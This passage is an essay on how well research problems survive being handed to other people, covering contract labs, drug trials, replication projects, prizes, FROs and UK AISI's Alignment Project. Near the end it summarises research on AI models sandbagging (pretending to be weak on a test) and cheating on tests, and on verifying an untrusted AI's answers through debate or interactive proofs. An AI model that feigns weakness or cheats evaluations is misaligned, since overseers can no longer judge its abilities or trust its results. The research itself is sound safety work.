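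Ought saw a similar drawback when groups answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Participants broke each question into smaller ones and usually had 90 seconds for each. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Ought thought participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time, so the handoffs mainly added work. It suspected that the time limit had made the task harder than necessary, and suggested limiting how much text people could pass on instead of limiting their time.

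### Judging one step of an argument

In a later experiment, Ought (2020) measured more directly what people lose when they see only part of the material. Someone read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotations from the review. Another reader added quotations meant to rebut it. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step, such as one small claim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. An argument passed only if the judges found every step likely.

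Ought tested 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, so they weren't relying on prior knowledge of the films. With the full arguments divided into steps, the judges' combined verdicts accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims, but also only 10 of the 24 true ones.

Even this result depends on a favorable choice of rules. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the outcome varied with how Ought combined their estimates and where it set the threshold for accepting a claim. Ought chose these rules after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping most accepted claims correct. Under another reasonable setting, only 60% of the accepted claims were true.

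The failures show that context is hard to pass on when it is scattered across a text. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. The whole review made clear that they were immature adults, since one of them had graduated from college, but the evidence was too scattered for any quotation of about 200 characters to correct the impression.

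Gaps in an argument were even harder to convey. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually glad that the film's artistic view of history had spread. The supporting claims all sounded relevant, and judges overlooked that none of them mentioned the supposed reason for being glad. The person writing the rebuttal saw the gap but could answer only with quotations, and the review contained no sentence stating what the argument had left out. Under the looser rules that Ought used to study its errors, judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed.

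Some of this loss would be easy to avoid. Ought proposed letting people explain their rebuttals in their own words, which would have exposed the gap in the argument about China. It also expected larger arguments with simpler steps to help, but had tested neither remedy. Some of the errors arose because the people who had read the full reviews sometimes wrote ambiguous claims or chose poor evidence, so those errors were not losses from the handoff.

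### Ideas that arrive well specified

These experiments suggest that competent strangers can carry out an idea with little trouble when the brief already contains a method, a feasible experiment and an accepted way to measure the result. They can fill in ordinary details such as prompts and datasets themselves. Many Labs 5 adds some evidence that further written advice from experts makes little difference once a method is written down. When the brief contains only a question, as in Landy and colleagues' project, equally skilled researchers may reach opposite answers.

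This helps a proposer only if she can write such a brief with reasonable effort. The fast test for prime numbers was easy to hand over because someone had already worked out that the problem needed one. Si and colleagues' executors likewise received proposals that already specified what to build and how to test it. Much of the work that depends on understanding the problem comes before the handoff, and the effort measured in these experiments mostly excludes it.

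A specification can also be complete enough to follow and still describe the wrong project. The AI proposals in Si and colleagues' study were clear enough for strangers to carry out, and reviewers liked them better than the human ones until they saw the results. The reviewers would probably also have missed a misread goal, such as a fact-checker built from a brief for a lie detector. They judged whether a paper was good and followed the written idea, but nobody asked the proposers whether it answered the question they cared about.

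Adding the missing group to Si and colleagues' experiment, by having the 19 human proposers carry out their own ideas, would cost a little under $60,000 plus computing, at the same rates of pay and with the same number of reviews. With 19 pairs, the experiment could probably detect only a large difference between proposers and strangers, perhaps a point on the ten-point scale. A bigger study could also let some proposers and some strangers revise the method as they worked, to test whether proposers are better at knowing when to change the plan.

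## Records of contract research and technology transfer

Companies regularly decide which research to do themselves and which to contract out, and they lose money if they decide badly. Universities license inventions for others to turn into products. The records of these handoffs cover thousands of projects, many of which lasted for years. But unlike Si and colleagues, who assigned ideas to strangers at random, managers tend to hand over work they expect to transfer well, so a good record of contract research may show only that they chose sensibly.

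### Laboratories for hire

In 1956, the economist George Stigler predicted that specialized laboratories selling research to other firms would expand rapidly. He saw no reason why they should be worse than laboratories inside companies. But in American manufacturing, their share of research staff had been falling for decades. Mowery (1983) studied the years 1900 to 1940 in *The relationship between intrafirm and contractual forms of industrial research*, and restated the main findings in *The Boundaries of the U.S. Firm in R&D* (1995). Independent laboratories employed 15.2% of the scientific professionals in industrial research in 1921 and 6.9% in 1946. They had grown, but companies' own laboratories had grown much faster.

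Many of the companies that hired an outside laboratory already had one of their own. Between 1930 and 1940, 51.8% of the Mellon Institute's clients had their own laboratory, as did 43.6% of the Battelle Institute's and 22.8% of Arthur D. Little's. Companies in general were much less likely to have one. Most of the work was fairly simple, such as analyzing materials. For the few projects that were more complex, the share of clients with their own laboratory rose to 47% at Battelle and 69.6% at Arthur D. Little.

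Mowery attributes this to the expertise a client needs to choose a contractor, judge its work and use the results, and even to pose a feasible problem. Wentworth similarly argues that a client's ignorance limits what it can get from anyone it hires. In 1916, an early advocate of industrial research suggested that small manufacturers could take their problems to shared laboratories, but according to Mowery, companies without a laboratory of their own had trouble getting even the limited services on offer.

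The figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. Companies with laboratories were probably larger and had more complicated questions, so they would have bought more complex research even if expertise made no difference to the results. The records also don't show whether expert clients got better answers.

Mowery also gives reasons why companies kept most research in-house. Much of what they needed to know came from their own factories and sales staff and was hard to pass on even within the company. Contracts for uncertain research couldn't cover everything that might happen, and a contractor with specialized equipment or staff could hold out for more money halfway through. Even complete plans could be slow to transfer. When Britain gave the United States its plans for the jet engine during the Second World War, redrawing them to suit American practice took ten months.

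But company laboratories also watched for outside inventions worth buying, usually at an early stage of development. Nobody could know in advance which projects would succeed, so a company that looked only at its own research risked missing something important. A company that buys an existing invention can examine what it is getting and doesn't have to describe something that nobody has made yet, as it would when commissioning research. It still needs people who can tell whether the invention is any good.

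### Which clinical trials drug companies send out

Drug companies decide separately for each clinical trial whether to use their own staff or a contractor, so researchers can compare in-house trials with outsourced ones. Pierre Azoulay did this in *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries* (2004), using records of 6,826 trials of 1,039 experimental drugs that 53 companies sponsored between 1995 and 1999. The companies hired contract research organizations, firms that run studies for others, to coordinate 17.3% of these trials. The annual share rose from 7.7% to 22.9%.

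Clinical monitors coordinate a trial and check that the forms doctors submit match the patients' records, which Azoulay calls producing data. They may also produce knowledge, by noticing something nobody had asked about and working out the cause. In one trial of a drug for pulmonary hypertension, patients were enrolling very slowly, and the monitors noticed that private clinics lagged far behind university hospitals. Every patient needed a lung biopsy to qualify, and the clinics had to send samples away and wait several days for the result, while the hospitals had it the same day. The company replaced the biopsy with a specialized X-ray, and enrollment improved greatly.

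Azoulay found that companies tended to keep in-house the trials in which this second kind of work mattered more. He couldn't observe its importance directly, so he used the share of a trial's sites that were academic medical centers. He reasoned that academics build careers on discoveries, while commercial clinics concentrate on keeping good records, so a company picks more academics when it hopes to learn something new. Academic centers made up 65% of the sites in trials that companies kept and 45% in trials they contracted out. After allowing for other differences, a trial with only academic sites had a 14.0% chance of going to a contractor, compared with 17.3% for a trial with the average mix of sites. The pattern held when he compared trials of the same drug, so it isn't only because some drugs are more complicated than others.

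Outsourcing varied similarly by type of disease. Companies outsourced 33% of trials in pain, anesthesia and musculoskeletal disease, but only 10% of cancer trials, which involve complicated science and very complex data.

One of Azoulay's checks is weaker than he suggests. Companies sometimes include academics for their prestige, especially in trials of drugs already on sale or for diseases that already have many treatments. If academic involvement otherwise indicates a search for knowledge, its link with keeping a trial in-house should be weaker in these two groups. Azoulay found no statistically significant difference in either group, and for diseases with many treatments the estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction, yet he takes the results as confirmation.

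Azoulay, who also interviewed staff at six drug companies and seven contractors, thinks the problem is the executor's incentives, whereas Polanyi, Naur and von Hippel thought mostly about what an executor doesn't know. Contractors based bonuses and promotions heavily on things they could count, such as the forms a monitor checked and the errors that turned up later. They also had monitors work on several clients' projects at once. Drug companies kept a monitor on one drug and relied on managers' overall judgment of the work, so a monitor who spent a week investigating slow enrollment could expect some credit for it. One manager described a contract that defined the contractor's duties line by line, and said, "Anything beyond the contract you do not get."

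A contractor's monitor might have had all the context and understood the goal, but still not mentioned the problem with the biopsies. A longer brief wouldn't help and could make matters worse, since the manager blamed the detailed list of duties for the contractor's failure to notice other things. The same could happen with the lie detector if a contractor who earns a bonus for an AUROC of 0.9 notices that the lies and the honest replies came from different models. If she reports it, she will probably lose the bonus.

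Some clients also complained that a contractor had promised them an experienced team and then sent beginners, which a better brief couldn't have prevented. They couldn't easily enforce the promise, because nobody could prove that the experienced staff hadn't left.

Drug companies know all this and use contractors anyway, because strong incentives help when a trial mostly requires fast and accurate data. Azoulay's study is therefore good evidence about which work managers think they can safely hand over. It can't show how much they would have lost by handing over the rest, because he had no measure of how well the trials went.

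### Contract laboratories repeating cancer experiments

Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers published between 2010 and 2012. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, and Science Exchange, an online marketplace for laboratory services, ran the project with 26 contract research organizations and 22 shared facilities at universities. They chose experiments by the influence of the papers, with much less regard to how easily another laboratory could carry them out, so the project is a better guide than drug trials to what happens when someone hands over an ordinary piece of research.

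Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, report that they could not design a complete protocol for any of the 193 experiments from the published papers alone and had to ask the original authors for details. For 17 experiments they needed only a few details, such as catalog numbers and cell density. They rated the gaps as moderate or worse for 99 experiments, about half. In one of the ten worst cases, the paper omitted the number of cells injected into each mouse, the injection method, and the days when measurements were taken.

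Some authors supplied nearly everything. In one study, the description of the mice fitted several strains, and the authors sent the stock numbers of the right ones. They also sent their ethics committee's rules for when to put a mouse down. These rules had determined how long the experiment lasted, which a reader could not have guessed from the paper.

Errington and colleagues rated the original authors as extremely or very helpful for 41% of the experiments. For 32%, the authors were not helpful at all or never replied. One author who answered most questions responded to a request for details with "a standard procedure was used". Authors who were asked more questions were only slightly less helpful (a correlation of -0.20), so the size of the request explains little of the difference in helpfulness.

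The team then wrote a detailed plan for each experiment, which experts reviewed before work began. The journal always invited at least one original author to take part in the review. Even so, 51 of the 76 experiments that laboratories started needed changes to the plan. The laboratories were able to make all the necessary changes in 21 of those 51 and none in 12.

| Stage | Experiments remaining |
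|---|---|
| Selected | 193 |
| Still planned after exchanges with the original authors | 110 |
| Submitted for expert review | 97 |
| Accepted | 87 |
| Started | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

In one experiment that needed extreme changes, the mice were supposed to glow once their tumors had grown enough for treatment to begin. The tumors grew, but the mice never glowed. The laboratory selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find a new schedule, and completed the experiment. In another experiment, at least 80% of the cells had to take up a certain gene. The laboratory obtained new cells and new DNA and tried changes that the original authors suggested, but never reached 80%, and the team stopped when the costs kept rising. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* (2021) covers all 11 papers for which at least one planned experiment was not completed.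 For four of these papers, work began but stopped without any results.

Budget decisions and paperwork, rather than missing knowledge, caused some of the losses in the table. The team dropped some workable experiments to save money for others that were further along. One group of authors agreed to share a piece of DNA, but the institutions still hadn't completed the legal agreement after more than a year, so the team remade the DNA itself.

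Finding a laboratory to do the work was quick. Science Exchange had already negotiated standard contracts, and a laboratory took six days on average to quote a price, while preparing a plan to submit for review took 30 weeks. The whole process averaged nearly four years per paper, and each completed experiment cost about $53,000. Most of the expense of a handoff like this comes from working out what to ask for and getting the experiments to work, and very little comes from hiring someone.

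In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021), Errington, Mathur and colleagues compared 158 effects from the 50 completed experiments with the original ones. Where the original paper had reported a positive effect with numbers, the typical effect in the repeat was 85% smaller. By the team's overall standard, which combined five tests, 46% of the effects they could assess held up.

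Errington and colleagues found no consistent, significant association between a repeat's success and whether the original authors had shared materials or given good explanations, or whether a contractor had done the work. If missing details or the contract laboratories' lack of the original researchers' skill had been the main problem, the repeats should have succeeded more often with the original authors' help, and perhaps less often when a contractor did the work. The best predictor of success was the size of the original effect, since small effects held up less often. This is what one would expect if many of the original findings were exaggerated or false.

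The test is not very sensitive, because the completed experiments came from only 23 papers and the factors were correlated. It also leaves out the experiments that failed earlier, including any that a missing detail stopped altogether, because they produced no result to compare. The laboratories had overcome the gaps in the 50 completed experiments, so it isn't surprising that the gaps no longer predicted much. The project therefore gives strong evidence that published papers leave out essential details, but only weak evidence about whether missing knowledge also distorts the results of completed work.

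An attempt to repeat one study of a bone cancer gives a reason to be careful when a proposer says that an executor failed for lack of context. The laboratory couldn't get all the original cell lines and planned to use others from the same disease. Expert reviewers raised no concern about this plan. When the repeat failed to find the original effect, the reviewers emphasized the different cell lines as a likely explanation. They also criticized the timing of an experiment, although it was the same as in the original. They may have been right about the cells, but only a further experiment could show it. A proposer can make such a claim more convincing by listing in advance the differences she thinks would matter.

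### Paying for the inventor's help

The original cancer researchers had little to gain from helping. When a company moves a technology to a new factory or buys a license to a university's invention, both sides usually want it to work, and they can pay for the help they need.

Teece (1977) measured the cost of such help in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, which is the source of the average that von Hippel cited, 19% of a project's budget. He counted the resources a company needs to transfer a manufacturing technology successfully, including engineers' time to explain and adapt the design, staff training, and the cost of getting the new plant to run properly. Transfers tended to cost less when the company had already put the technology into use several times. Its engineers had probably learned what newcomers need to know, so a proposer who hands over the same problem repeatedly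 may also get better at it.

A research problem is very different from a factory, but the figure gives a sense of scale. In a four-week project like the lie detector, 19% of the time would be nearly four working days of explanation, whereas the researcher in the example wrote one page. The true cost of transferring know-how may be higher than Teece's average, because he studied transfers that companies had thought worth attempting and had completed successfully. The most difficult technologies may never have left the original plant.

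Universities hand over inventions at a much earlier stage. Richard Jensen and Marie Thursby surveyed the licensing offices of 62 American research universities for *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale* (2001). The offices estimated that 71% of the inventions they licensed needed further cooperation from the inventor to succeed commercially. Nearly half were no more than a proof of concept when licensed, and only 12% were ready for commercial use. These figures are the offices' estimates, and nobody tested whether a company could have succeeded without the inventor. But the offices had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since an invention that needs its inventor is harder to license.

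Jensen and Thursby also note that an inventor who has already received a fixed fee has no financial reason to keep helping. They argue that her income should depend on the product's success, for instance through royalties or shares. Azoulay described the same problem for the recipient of the work. In a research handoff, the problem could affect both sides. A mentor whose name will be on the paper has a reason to answer a fellow's questions in the eighth week, while a prize sponsor's staff may not.

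*Engaging the Inventor* (Agrawal 2006) examined 124 licenses of inventions from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Companies that involved the inventor directly in development were more likely to bring the invention to market, and did better with it commercially. Agrawal attributes this largely to latent knowledge, his term for what the inventor could have written down but didn't, such as the results of failed experiments. Scientists seldom publish these, so a company may unknowingly repeat them. Latent knowledge resembles relational tacit knowledge in Collins's scheme, and a better document could in principle supply some of it.

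Agrawal didn't assign inventors to companies at random, though. An inventor may give more time to a license that is already going well, and a company may try harder to involve her when it expects the product to succeed. Either would produce the same pattern even if her advice made no difference. The finding is more convincing together with Jensen and Thursby's survey, but neither shows how much difference a given amount of help makes.

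Both studies also cover only inventions that a company chose to license. A company that couldn't see how to develop an invention, even with help, would not have licensed it, so the inventions hardest to hand over are missing from both studies. The true share that needs the inventor may therefore be higher than 71%. On the other hand, inventions simple enough for anyone to use from the published description may not need a license, and these are missing too.

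### Handoffs that outperformed the people who kept the problem

Some records suggest that a project can do better after moving from one organization to another. *Firm Boundaries, Technological Relevance, and the Rate of Project Development* (2005) followed 2,114 drug development projects between 1980 and 2003. Drugs that companies developed in alliance with another firm succeeded more often than others. The advantage was largest when the drug was close to what the company taking it on already knew. This fits von Hippel's view that the same information is easier to pass to some people than to others.

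However, the drugs that failed in alliances took longer to fail. Diluted judgment would explain this if the company that had taken over a drug was slower to see that it should stop. But the company might also have been reluctant to give up something it had paid for, or its contract might have made stopping difficult. The higher success rate could also be due to how companies choose which drugs to take on. They presumably look for promising ones, so the drugs might have done equally well if the original firm had kept them.

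The best-known evidence in favor of outsiders comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies offer rewards for solving scientific problems. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani (2010) studied 166 of these problems, which had attracted more than 12,000 scientists. Solvers were more likely to win when the problem was further from their field. Women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani regarded as further from the scientific establishment, also did better than men. In an earlier analysis of the same problems, Lakhani, Jeppesen and two colleagues (2007) found that outsiders had solved about 30% of them, although the companies' own laboratories had generally been unable to.

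This is evidence that lost context is not always harmful. A chemist who reads a chemistry problem will probably think of the methods other chemists have already tried. A biologist may not know those methods, and may recognize the problem as one her own field solved years ago. She also doesn't know the company's assumptions about what can't work. Missing context may also help explain the unexpected successes of Wen and colleagues' agents.

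The companies' choice of problems makes the finding less general than it sounds. Suppose a company's chemists face 100 problems and solve 80. The company posts the other 20, and outsiders solve six. The outsiders did better than the chemists on the posted problems, but they might have solved only 30 of the 80 that the chemists solved. The choice also affects comparisons among the outsiders. The chemists' failure has shown that the usual methods of chemistry don't work on these 20 problems, which puts other chemists at a disadvantage and gives biologists a chance to do better. On problems that nobody had tried yet, people close to the field might well do best.

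Solvers also choose which problems to work on. A biologist is unlikely to spend weeks on a chemistry problem unless she already sees a way to solve it, whereas a chemist may enter just because the problem is in her field. The distant solvers who take part are therefore probably better suited to the problem than distant scientists in general. A proposer who gave her problem to a random biologist should not expect the same advantage.

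Posting a problem also lets many people try it. If 200 solvers each have a 0.2% chance of success, and their chances are independent, the company has about a one in three chance of getting at least one solution. Giving the problem to only one of them would almost certainly fail. A funder can use this advantage in a prize contest, but a mentor with one fellow can't. The advantage also depends on being able to tell easily which entry works, since a proposer who needs a month to judge each of 50 serious attempts has only replaced the work of solving the problem with the work of judging entries.

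Before a company can post a problem, someone has to describe it to strangers without giving away trade secrets, state what a solution must achieve, and make sure the company can test the entries. A request for a way to make a certain molecule from cheap ingredients, with a minimum yield and purity, meets these conditions. A request to find out why a promising drug keeps doing poorly in trials probably doesn't, because the answer could lie anywhere and the company may not recognize it. The InnoCentive results cover only problems that someone had already mostly defined, as do most prize contests in alignment. The researcher who wanted a lie detector could post her problem once she had chosen a dataset and a score. Entrants might then raise the score by methods she would never have thought of, but they would have little reason to ask whether she had chosen the right score.

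A company could find out how much its choice of problems matters by posting some for outsiders before its own scientists had worked on them. It would pick these problems at random, give the same ones to its scientists, and compare the solutions without knowing who produced them. It would also have to include problems that are hard to write down, and record how long its staff spent trying to write them down.

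## Organisations and funders that fix the problem before choosing who will solve it

The companies that posted problems on InnoCentive had their own researchers and posted the problems those researchers couldn't solve. Some organizations exist only to solve one problem, and some funders choose problems before they know who will work on them. The person who framed the problem may then lead the work, oversee it from a funding agency, or publish a brief and wait for applications.

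### Putting the proposer in charge

In *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* (2022), Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues proposed the focused research organization (FRO), a nonprofit start-up that builds one tool or dataset that many scientists need. Its full-time scientists, engineers and executives would have $20 million to $100 million and about five years to reach milestones set in advance, such as improving an instrument's resolution tenfold. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* explains, universities give little credit for large team projects that may not produce papers, and companies can't profit from a tool that anyone can use freely.

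Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded a nonprofit, Convergent Research, in 2021 to launch focused research organizations (FROs). They and two colleagues describe the results in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025). They looked for projects that 10 to 30 people could finish in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. One of their FROs, E11 Bio, is trying to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper.

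The people who propose a focused research organisation (FRO) often go on to run it. The person in charge then already knows why the problem matters and can decide whether a surprising result changes the goal. She still has to explain the problem to her staff, but they work together every day, as Polanyi and Naur recommended. FROs also contract out parts of the work that can be done separately, where von Hippel would expect little understanding to be lost. Forest Neurotech, which develops brain implants, saved months by using another company's ultrasound chip.

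The last handoff comes when the FRO closes and someone else takes over its tool. Convergent asks each FRO to plan for this from the start and to recruit a committee of experts to help spread the tool.

Keeping the proposer in charge has a drawback, because a scientist who frames a problem well may manage people badly. According to Marblestone, Gamick and their colleagues, some founders struggled to make big decisions quickly, release imperfect work or run a growing team. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires with industry experience.

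The American defense research agency DARPA, and the agencies modeled on it, keep the proposer involved while outside teams do the research. A 2019 study of this "ARPA model" by Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney emphasized the authority of the program manager, who designs a program, selects the projects and actively manages them. The teams can therefore keep learning from the proposer after the handoff. A program manager who wanted a lie detector might fund four teams, notice after three months that one was building a fact-checker, and redirect it. She would have less influence over the many small choices each team makes between meetings. DARPA's managers also usually stay only a few years, so a successor may know the program's purpose mainly from documents.

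### Results without a comparison group

By 2026, Convergent had launched ten FROs with hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*. The essay credits FROs with the largest map yet of which drugs act on which targets in the body, a global atlas for an ocean-based method of removing carbon dioxide, and a 27-fold cut in the cost of studying proteins. *Field Notes* describes what may be the same protein work as a nearly 30-fold increase in how many samples a laboratory can process in parallel. The two measures differ because each sample also has costs that don't fall when more samples run together.

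These are substantial results, but the people reporting them founded FROs or campaigned for them. Neither essay compares FROs with similar teams funded in another way, or counts the milestones FROs missed. IFP's *Fund Organizations, Not Projects*, which favors giving researchers control of both money and research design, says many of the new research organizations are too young to have clear results. The Federation of American Scientists mentions an essay by Azoulay in *Science* that questions whether government funding is the right way to expand independent laboratories.

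Convergent could create a comparison group fairly easily, because it estimates that science has 100 to 200 problems suitable for an FRO, far more than it can support. It could draw lots to choose which to support among proposals it considers equally good, then check after seven years whether anyone had built the tool each one proposed. With perhaps ten projects in each group, only a large difference would be detectable, but the comparison would still be better evidence than a list of successes.

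The founders are more open about milestones. They had modeled many of their milestones on DARPA's contracts, which specify numerical targets, and found that nobody could reliably forecast the right targets years ahead. FROs now keep a long-term aim, revise their near-term goals several times a year, and set points at which to consider abandoning the project. Simon would have expected this, since he thought some requirements emerge only during the work.

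Flexible milestones make a FRO harder for outsiders to judge. If a team promises a hundredfold saving and later settles for tenfold, an outsider can't easily tell whether the team learned that tenfold was enough or fell short. A funder that wants accountability will therefore be tempted to fix the targets again. The US National Science Foundation plans to spend up to $1.5 billion on independent teams through its X-Labs program, paying them when they reach milestones. Unless the teams can renegotiate those milestones, the program will repeat the mistake that Convergent's founders say they made.

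None of the FROs that Marblestone, Gamick and their colleagues describe works mainly on AI safety. The closest develops Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, which could help make other software more secure. Convergent also ran an open call with ARIA, a British government research agency, in areas that included mathematics for safe AI. It received nearly 100 applications and chose five teams for a six-month residency to develop their ideas, which include hardware for governing AI. Convergent is also considering FROs for controlling AI systems.

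The format would suit some alignment problems better than others. A FRO could spend five years building a large collection of lies told by language models, with evidence for each that the model knew the truth. The format would be less suited to working out which kinds of lie matter, because nobody can say in advance what a finished answer would look like.

### Problems written for other disciplines

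UK AISI's Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026. Its first round drew applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The project has no program managers in DARPA's sense and does not build teams.

Many of the problems it offers come from *debate*, a proposed way of training AI in which two systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Its supporters hope that honest arguments will win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety argument for this approach, and solutions to these problems are meant to fill the gaps in that argument.

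One of the problems is finding the situations in which a model would behave badly. Researchers who study models' internal workings can work on this instead of the broader task of explaining an entire network, and researchers working on debate can assume that someone will solve the problem. The division works only if the eventual solution has the properties the debate researchers assumed, so someone who understands both parts has to check that it does.

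The written briefs are more detailed than the one-page request for a lie detector. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* covers four areas. For each, it explains the problem and why it matters, lists two to five example questions, and recommends reading. It is most useful where it identifies which of economists' usual assumptions fail. For example, the economist Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do should, under certain conditions, simply pay a share of the output. UK AISI points out that this result assumes the worker can't do anything severely harmful, such as sabotage, and that this isn't a safe assumption about an AI agent. An economist would know Carroll's theorem but might not have seen why this assumption matters so much for AI agents.

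The brief doesn't rank its questions, describe approaches that the team tried and abandoned, or give a test for whether an answer would be useful. UK AISI does warn applicants that some areas have more detail mainly because its staff and collaborators have worked on them, not because they matter more. Without that warning, a newcomer could reasonably conclude from the number of questions about debate that it was the most promising approach.

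Applicants could learn more in person. UK AISI talked with the 101 shortlisted applicants about how their research would lead to safer AI, which gave staff a chance to notice if anyone had misunderstood the goal before awarding any funding. UK AISI also helped organize a conference for outside experts in October 2025, where its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said that nobody yet knows whether alignment is more like a security problem or a search for good training methods. An outsider who reads only a list of well-defined questions could easily miss this uncertainty.

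Irving has since left to cofound a research organization called Resolution, according to 80,000 Hours. Colleagues who helped frame the problems can still advise grantees, but the person who proposed a problem may leave the funder before a long grant ends.

### What two groups of grantees did with their problems

Mechanism design is a branch of economics that studies which rules and rewards will lead people with private information to act as the designer wants. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, extend it to AI agents whose preferences, abilities and knowledge are all unknown. They assume that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one.

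In one application, a developer tests a model and then decides which actions to permit. The best action depends on circumstances about which the model has more information than she does. When the best action is 10 on some scale, a model with a bias of 2 would choose 12 if permitted. The developer's loss is the square of the distance from the best action, so here it would be 4.

If more capable models are less biased, the developer can give more freedom to models that score well on the test. A capable model then has no reason to score badly on purpose, and a weak one can't score above its ability. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the developer can do as well as if she had known each model's ability and bias from the start. But if more capable models are more biased, she would want to restrict those that score well, so they would pretend to be weak. She then learns nothing useful from the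 test and can do no better than to allow every model the same actions.

This problem was unusually easy to hand over. The brief cited earlier work by Bergemann and Morris and asked how to use it, so the researchers who took it on already knew the methods better than those who proposed it. They also had contact with the people behind the brief, and they thank Pfau and Cecilia Wood, who posted it online as *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025).

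The grantees were free to change direction, unlike the executors in Si and colleagues' experiment. When UK AISI announced the grant, it described plans to study how AI systems adapt to users' preferences over time and what they should remember or forget. None of the paper's five applications addresses either topic, though later papers from the project may.

Bergemann and colleagues call their setting oversimplified and hope it will lead to empirical work. Their assumption that a model can't fake an ability needs particular care, because current models sometimes cheat on tests. A weak, badly biased model that cheated successfully would get the freedom meant for a capable, well-behaved one.

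The other group started from a requirement stated by Irving and his colleague Simon Marshall. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted party convinces a much weaker one that an answer is correct. Most classical results about these proofs need an exact mathematical description of every step of the computation. Nobody can give such a description of human judgment, such as a lawyer's decision about whether a contract clause is sound, so theorists treat it as a black box that they can query but not inspect. Irving and Marshall argued that a result about interactive proofs matters for AI safety only if it still holds when the computation uses such a black box.

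Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, accepted this requirement but rejected the setup UK AISI had built around it. Debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. They thought this might be unrealistic, so they looked for a method that needs only one system.

Other researchers had proved that no such method works for every task. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore studied two special cases, including tasks whose final answer stays the same if a small share of the human judgments change. In one of their methods, the AI system commits to a complete list of questions and human answers, which it can't alter later, and proves that its conclusion follows from the list. A person then checks a random sample of the answers. If the conclusion would stay the same despite errors in 1% of the list, it can be false only if more than 1% of the answers are wrong. In that case,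 200 random checks would miss every error at most about 13% of the time, whether the list has ten thousand answers or ten million.

So outside experts could tell from a one-sentence requirement which results would be useful, and they questioned an assumption the proposers had relied on. But they solved an easier problem than the one UK AISI most needs to solve. Its alignment team wants a procedure that detects when a few wrong human judgments could change the conclusion, and then reports that it is uncertain. Chen, Kalai and Xi's method assumes that a few wrong judgments can't change the conclusion. They also leave open what to do when people can't describe how to perform the task at all, which is closer to the situation that worries Wentworth.

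The grant may have had little to do with their choice of problem. Their references show that they consulted Irving and Marshall's post in June 2025, a month before the Alignment Project opened. The public post may have been enough to interest them, and the money may have helped them continue.

Established experts from other fields have thus produced work that bears on the problems they were given, although Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could usefully hire such people. Both groups leave practical tests for later, so it is too early to say how much their results will help. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) builds on this work, citing both the black-box requirement and Bergemann and colleagues' paper, and warns that honest debaters who follow the rules may still disclose information they shouldn't. A researcher assigned only to make honesty win would have had little reason to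 raise this objection to the framing.

Some grantees in turn hand part of the work to AI. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which the Alignment Project helped fund, acknowledges using AI for ideas and to run experiments under the researchers' supervision. A problem set by UK AISI may therefore reach an AI agent through a grantee who had to interpret it first.

A fairer assessment would follow all 60 funded projects and the 41 shortlisted applicants who received nothing, which would help show what the grants achieved. To learn what the briefs contribute, UK AISI could give some applicants a short description of a problem and others the full version. Its staff could then judge how well each proposal addressed the problem the staff had in mind, without knowing which version the applicant had received.

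### Who can frame a new line of research

A funder that wants its grantees to frame more of the problems themselves has to find people who are good at it. MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders, for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024). The study distinguishes "connectors", who turn theoretical concerns into new lines of empirical research, from "iterators", who advance an existing line through rapid experiments, and "amplifiers", who mainly manage and communicate. Safety teams at the largest AI companies mostly wanted iterators.

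This fits the claim that alignment has more good problems than people to work on them, but it doesn't show that the field has enough connectors. A team that is hiring usually already has a research direction and wants help with it, while someone with a new direction may start her own team. If so, employers' answers would understate the field's need for connectors.

The interviews also predate AI agents that can run long series of experiments. If agents take over more of the iterators' work, as Africa expects, a team that would have hired five iterators in 2024 may now have more use for one person who can tell the agents what to study.

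## Alignment problems in which the framing was the hard part

Some alignment researchers have done a connector's work in public, so anyone can compare what the proposers asked for with what the executors did. Three of the problems they posed were how to get an AI system to report what it knows, how to build one that lets people switch it off, and how to collect stories that record their authors' thoughts.

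### A diamond, a camera and a fake

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting an AI system to tell people something that it knows and they can't check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published the report, and the problem became known as ELK.

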